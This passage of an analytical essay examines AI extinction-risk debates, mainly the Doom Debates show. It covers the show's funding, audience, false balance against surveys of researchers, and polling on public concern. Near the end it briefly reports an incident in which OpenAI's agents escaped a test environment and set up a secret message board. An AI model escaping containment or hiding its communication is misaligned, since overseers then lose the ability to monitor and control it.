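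Shapira compared himself to a "camper", a player in a shooting game who stays in one place and shoots whoever comes past. He said he wasn't pushing himself to learn something new, but that the world needed someone to repeat the warning. He also said that he tries to see things as they are, and that more than half of what he says in debates restates the guest's position so that the guest can correct it. Both descriptions can be true, but the first makes it hard to treat the show as mainly a test of his beliefs.

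### Do critics have standing inside the group?

A group could send its best speakers to debate outsiders and still punish dissent among its own members. MIRI's record on dissent is fairly good. In late 2021 it published long written arguments between Yudkowsky and researchers who disagreed with him, including Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. Ngo, Shah and Paul Christiano were then to answer readers' questions alongside Yudkowsky, which would let readers put the same question to both sides.

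A year later, Christiano and Gabriel Alfour debated on Slack, in a series that Alfour's company, Conjecture, held with other organizations. Alfour, the pessimist, thought that companies were racing to build AGI, that alignment was hard in ways people handle badly, and that little time remained. They published both a transcript and a summary, so readers could check whether the summary was fair.

These exchanges show that a researcher could dispute Yudkowsky's conclusions and remain a respected colleague. But the dissenters all worked on AI safety and took the danger seriously. Someone who rejects the whole subject will find it harder to win that respect. Smith says in *My thoughts on AI safety* that researchers at a Christmas party found his reasons for not being very afraid novel and interesting. Readers downvoted the skeptic on von Wendt's post, but in the comments on *Did Bengio and Tegmark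 lose a debate about AI x-risk*, another reader pointed out that Tegmark's argument from rocks to nuclear weapons was itself a heuristic, which is what von Wendt had criticized the skeptics for using.

### The same tests for skeptics

The skeptics chose able opponents in the best-known debates. Mitchell debated Russell, and later Bengio and Tegmark. Pinker also debated Russell, though he later turned down a debate with Alexander.

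Debaters do not always make clear what would change their minds. Griffiths asked LeCun what he would need to see to become as concerned as Geoffrey Hinton. LeCun replied that Hinton had recently had "some sort of epiphany" about the speed of progress, and that he disagreed with Hinton about whether intelligent systems would seek to dominate. In the Hub's transcript, LeCun never names an observation that would have worried him. He said people would not build an unsafe AI, just as they had abandoned nuclear-powered cars and rockets, but he did not explain how anyone would know that an AI was unsafe.

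Hotz identified a crux only after his debate with Yudkowsky. He suggested that they disagreed about whether advanced AIs would resemble formal systems, which others can reason about exactly, or "inscrutable weight matrices", the huge tables of numbers inside today's models. He expected AIs to resemble the matrices "forever", a prediction that would take a long time to test.

Matthew Adelstein, a blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, made his skepticism easier to attack by publishing the calculation behind it. He multiplied the probabilities of several steps to get a p(doom) of 2.6%, and debated that estimate with Shapira in February 2026. Shapira objected that splitting an event into many stages can make its probability look too small. Neither persuaded the other, but anyone who disagrees with Adelstein can say which step is wrong and recalculate the result.

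Skeptics have done better than advocates at revising their estimates, mainly because of Smith, who published his earlier view, said what he had got wrong and gave a new number. Pinker has kept his conclusion despite several failed predictions about what AI could do, much as Shapira has kept his 50% estimate.

Narayanan and Kapoor took a larger risk in their joint statement with three of the people who wrote "AI 2027". They agreed that strong AGI, if it arrived within a decade, would not be a normal technology, so they said in advance what would prove their "normal technology" label wrong. The other three expect strong AGI by then, so at least one side should have to concede something within about ten years.

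## Did the debates bring the doom thesis a larger audience?

Advocates can gain listeners from a debate even if they learn nothing from it, and Shapira hopes to. In *Humanity's forum for high-quality discourse about AI extinction risk*, Doom Debates' appeal on the charity funding site Manifund, he says the show is "steadily moving the Overton window", the range of opinions that the public treats as respectable. He wants everyone to have a thoughtful position on extinction, "ideally one that doesn't dismiss it as meaningless or <1% chance".

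The appeal is not neutral, because it asks people to put the chance of extinction above 1% rather than to think about it and reach their own answer. When Noah Smith first appeared on the show, he put the chance at 0.1% and gave his reasons. By the appeal's standard, he still needed to raise his estimate.

### Who pays for Doom Debates, and who watches

By September 2026, viewers had given the show more than $250,000, including $200,000 from one person. The donations listed in the appeal imply a total between about $268,000 and $381,000, which means this donor gave between half and three-quarters of the money. YouTube advertising and paid subscriptions each bring in only about $5,000 a year.

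The show spends $150,000 a year, with $120,000 going to its producer, Ori Nagel, and the rest to interns and outside help. Shapira takes no income from it. In *Would You Consider Supporting Doom Debates?*, Shapira describes Nagel as a public relations expert who had increased the social media following of the campaign group ControlAI tenfold.

These accounts are relevant to the suspicion that rich donors orchestrate the alarm. Parker Thayer traced the network's money to Moskovitz and Tallinn. Shapira knows Tallinn and Tegmark personally and had applied to the media program of their Future of Life Institute, but it had given him nothing by February 2026. The show depends on a few wealthy believers, but they seem to have discovered it as viewers.

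People watch more than 20,000 hours of Doom Debates on YouTube each month and download its podcast episodes more than 10,000 times. Shapira estimates that the Dwarkesh Podcast's audience is about 25 times as large, measured in hours. He hopes to make his own audience 10 to 100 times larger within three years. In *Why I Started Doom Debates*, a talk to people who make videos about AI safety, Shapira (2026) said that 96% of his viewers were men and that about one in ten of his invitations succeeded.

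### How a debate can work as publicity

An advocate who cared only about spreading the warning would still have a reason to join a debate they expected to lose. When a respected skeptic agrees to appear, the audience learns that the question is worth debating. Bengio and Tegmark lost votes in Toronto, but The Hub's headline still suited the goal of spreading their warning.

A skeptic can also help move the Overton window without conceding anything. Matthew Adelstein went on Doom Debates to defend a p(doom) of 2.6%, which he and Shapira both considered low. That is still above the 1% that Shapira asks for, so a viewer fully convinced by Adelstein would have ended up with the kind of position the show exists to promote.

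An invitation can be useful even if the person refuses it. Shapira and Nagel post trading-card-style pictures with a prominent person's face and the word "Invited", and they encourage people to like the posts. Shapira said the show would have succeeded when ignoring such an invitation was no longer convenient, and he named Pinker, Andreessen and Sacks among the people he wanted as guests.

Disagreement probably also attracts viewers. One of the video makers at the talk had tried to present both sides neutrally, and told Shapira that this "doesn't really engage as well". Shapira advised him to "be explicit that P(Doom) is insanely high". Another video maker had no p(doom) because he hadn't considered the matter deeply enough, and Shapira told him, "you should get one today."

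That advice puts the message before the reasoning that should produce it. Shapira also urged the group to make it acceptable to admit "the truth that we're doomed", although he had just put his own estimate at about 50%, with a range of 10% to 90%. At 50%, humanity is as likely to survive as not, so his slogan, at least in this talk, far overstated his estimate.

But anyone who wanted only publicity would have cheaper options. Chen and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, proposed a way to compare channels for donors. They multiply the minutes that people watch by factors for the quality of the audience and the message. One factor runs from 1, for exactly the message a donor wants to spread, to −1, for its exact opposite. They did not rate Doom Debates, but their method can be applied to a debate. If the advocate speaks for a share *a* of the time and the skeptic's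 minutes count as −1, the average score is

*a* − (1 − *a*) = 2*a* − 1.

If both sides speak for equal time, the score is zero. If the advocate speaks for 60% of the time, the score is 0.2, so the debate needs five times as much viewing to match a one-sided video. The calculation is crude, because viewers may reject the skeptic's argument, and some people who would never watch a lecture will watch a debate. Chen and Abramovitch also found that well-made videos of 5 to 30 minutes gave better value than long podcasts, though one video maker replied that they had underestimated the viewing of his short clips about tenfold.

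Shapira's choice of format is therefore slight evidence that he values the arguments themselves. It is only slight because he has other reasons to prefer debating. He enjoys the attention, and he told the video makers that he didn't see anyone debating AI doom better than he does.

### The critics' complaint, and some replies

Many critics think such publicity distorts public understanding. They object that putting two speakers on each side can make a contested forecast look like the opinion of half the experts, and that an evening about extinction leaves no time for the harm AI does now. Mitchell made the second complaint during the Munk debate. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine learning researcher Tim van Erven called talk of extinction a "smokescreen" for urgent present problems. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *What are AI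 researchers worried about?* that "a few powerful voices" dominate a public debate that highlights extreme promises and threats.

Van Erven and O'Donovan's team were writing about public discussion in general, and newspapers can create the same impression without a debate. After Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Brian Phillips complained in The Ringer's *The AI Apocalypse Bracket* (2026) that most coverage amounted to "some experts say one thing … other experts say something else!" A debate at least lets the audience hear why the experts disagree, but they won't learn how many experts hold each view unless a moderator tells them.

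Michaël Trazzi, a sympathiser who makes videos about AI safety, worried in a comment on the Manifund appeal that the "doom debate" framing might make the movement look like an "apocalyptic cult" rather than a technical field. He later watched more episodes and decided to donate, but did not say that his worry had gone away.

Debates give skeptics the same audience as advocates of the doom thesis. In Toronto the skeptics were more persuasive, if the small swing means anything. Few skeptics who decline invitations will find another audience with so many people to persuade.

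As for distraction, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, has argued that societies can manage several risks at once. On the public, Hoes and Gilardi's experiments support him, and so does O'Donovan and colleagues' comparison of AI researchers with the British public. When each group chose from a list of AI's harms, both put disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime at the top. The public answered in 2023, the year extinction first became a regular subject in the news. These studies don't cover politicians or investors.

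Shapira could also say that someone can try to persuade people and still argue fairly. Lawyers try to win, but they still have to answer the other side's evidence. Because he states his aim, viewers can take it into account. When a commenter on the appeal suggested that each debate end with both sides saying what evidence would change their minds, so that viewers could check later, he answered, "Good idea, I'll try it on some guests!" If he does it regularly, the show will test his beliefs better than it has so far.

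### Do experts divide evenly?

A debate that presents two sides as equals creates false balance only if expert opinion heavily favors one side. The survey results seem to conflict on whether it does, mainly because the survey questions differed.

O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. Asked the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer at 11%, followed by other misuse, misinformation and jobs. In another question, 87% said AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. The team called its results "a clear corrective to the media hype" in RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

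But in the survey that Alexander cited, also from 2024, more than half of the researchers put the chance of extinction or a similar loss of power at 10% or higher.

Both results can be right. A researcher who sees a 10% chance of extinction this century may still worry most about fraud and fake videos, which are already here. The 3% also leaves out the 4% whose main worry was "alignment and control". The 3% is a good measure of how many researchers put extinction first, but not of how many think it could happen.

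How unbalanced an evenly divided stage would be therefore depends on the motion:

| Motion | Researchers in favor | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction is the most worrying thing about AI | 3% | O'Donovan and colleagues |
| AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 9% | O'Donovan and colleagues |
| The chance of extinction or a similar loss of power is at least 10% | More than half | 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers |

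Equal sides would greatly exaggerate support for the first two motions, but not for the third.

False balance can also favor skeptics who call the risk negligible. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of researchers, the median answer was 5%, and only a minority answered below 1%. LeCun, who compared the danger to an asteroid strike, was therefore less typical of researchers than his equal share of the debate suggested. The same is true of Yudkowsky, who thinks doom is nearly certain. Even committed advocates are usually less pessimistic than he is. When 59 leading figures in existential risk and AI safety were surveyed in February 2026, their median estimate for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, half of Shapira's estimate. A debate between someone at 50% and someone at 0.1% leaves out the researcher at 5% or 10%, who may be the most representative expert. Adding a third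 speaker with that view would correct this better than changing the number of speakers on each side.

Neither kind of survey deserves complete trust. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the 2023 survey treated AI researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that an organisation focused on existential risk ran it. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that every respondent who finished was asked about outcomes like extinction in two different ways. The median answer was 5% for three of the four wordings and 10% for the other. One leading question therefore probably didn't produce the figure, but the researchers could still have been guessing.

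O'Donovan's team invited 99,516 people, and only 4.3% of them are in its final sample. Researchers who answer a survey about their worries may differ from those who ignore it. All of these researchers also answered before AI agents began working unsupervised for hours and solving famous math problems, so they might answer differently now.

### How far the debates reached

The debates took up a subject that was already in the news. On 30 May 2023, three weeks before the Munk Debate, hundreds of experts and public figures signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, shared it, and reporters asked the White House about it. The Munk Debate sold out a hall with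 about 2,600 seats, and the organisers may well have chosen the motion because so many people were already talking about it.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached the New York Times bestseller list in 2025. Book sales can't be compared exactly with signatures or viewing hours, but the book gave reporters a reason to interview Yudkowsky and Soares, while few news organisations report on podcast episodes.

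The wave of September 2026 was larger than either. According to The Ringer, every major publication and television news platform analysed the danger after Coxon's posts. Amodei then called for slower development, and Altman, Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg agreed. Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon joined the call from opposite ends of American politics, and President Trump angrily rejected it. On public radio, WNYC's *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* presented the disagreement without two opposing speakers. Brooke Gladstone spent about twenty minutes asking one journalist how the people who exaggerate AI's power and the people who minimize it might both be wrong.

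Doom Debates is tiny by comparison. Suppose that every hour of viewing and every podcast download came from a different American. The show would then reach about 360,000 people a year, or 0.13% of the country's roughly 270 million adults. If it persuaded every one of them, national concern would rise by about an eighth of a percentage point. More generally, the change in national opinion is

share of adults reached × share of those reached who change their minds.

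To raise concern among American adults by 5 percentage points, debates would have to persuade 13.5 million of them. If debates persuaded one viewer in ten, which would be a remarkable success, they would need 135 million American viewers. The better-known debates on larger channels reached many more people than Shapira does, but nothing suggests they reached that many.

Shapira doesn't claim to have brought the thesis a larger audience. He told the video makers that his show was at "maybe about one percent of where it needs to be", and called it the top of a funnel, where people discover the subject before they go on to something else. He hopes to influence the powerful through people who already have an audience, and he values the occasional sign on X that the chief executive of a large technology company has noticed the show. A small audience doesn't rule out that kind of influence, since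 one legislator or journalist may matter more than 100,000 other viewers.

### What happened to public concern

The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". The figures below come from YouGov (2023) for April, YouGov (2023) for November, YouGov (2024) and YouGov (2025):

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
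|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| 2024 | 39% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

The first poll came before the statement on extinction, the Munk Debate, and Yudkowsky's and Leahy's debates with Hotz. The second came after all of them, and concern had not risen. Doom Debates began in mid-2024, and the lowest figure for concern came about nine months later. Concern might have fallen further without the debates, but if they caused the later rise, the two-year delay needs explaining.

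YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) shows a similar gap between the parties, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling AI's risks very serious. The debates may not explain this gap, since arguments about orthogonality and alignment have no obvious appeal to one party, and Shapira has appeared on Bannon's show. People may instead have been following their political leaders, since Trump and Sacks had both dismissed the alarm.

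Polls with other wordings give higher totals. Common Dreams reported one in *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), and two weeks later Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Because their wording differs from YouGov's, these figures can't be added to the table above. Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) compared five surveys of general attitudes to AI and found that wording affects the results a good deal. For example, when Pew offered a middle answer, 37% chose it. But in every survey, more people were negative than positive.

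Being concerned about AI is also very different from accepting the doom thesis. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. Mitchell, who considered misuse the only plausible route to catastrophe, would have agreed with the majority. In Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), 64% held that view, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. People who accepted the doom thesis would presumably want more than a slowdown.

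Other explanations for the rise fit the timing better than the debates do. In *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, Landymore (2026) took a Politico poll as a sign that people believed what AI company leaders were telling them. Phillips asked why a thread by an unknown employee got more attention than Stephen Hawking's 2014 warning or the 2023 statement. He suspected the reason was recent incidents, especially one in July in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and set up a secret message board. Such an incident gives people a reason to worry regardless of who argues better.

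Polls cannot separate these causes, because the incidents, the executives' warnings, the campaigning and the debates all reached the same public within a few months. An ordinary poll also could not detect an effect as small as Doom Debates could plausibly have had. A pollster would need more than a million respondents before and another million after to distinguish a rise of 0.13 points from chance. A better study would invite a random half of a large panel to watch a debate, then follow both halves for months.

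Until somebody does that, the best evidence of indirect influence is what influential viewers and guests say changed their minds. Noah Smith has a large readership and is the kind of person Shapira hopes to reach, but he did not credit their first debate with raising his estimate.
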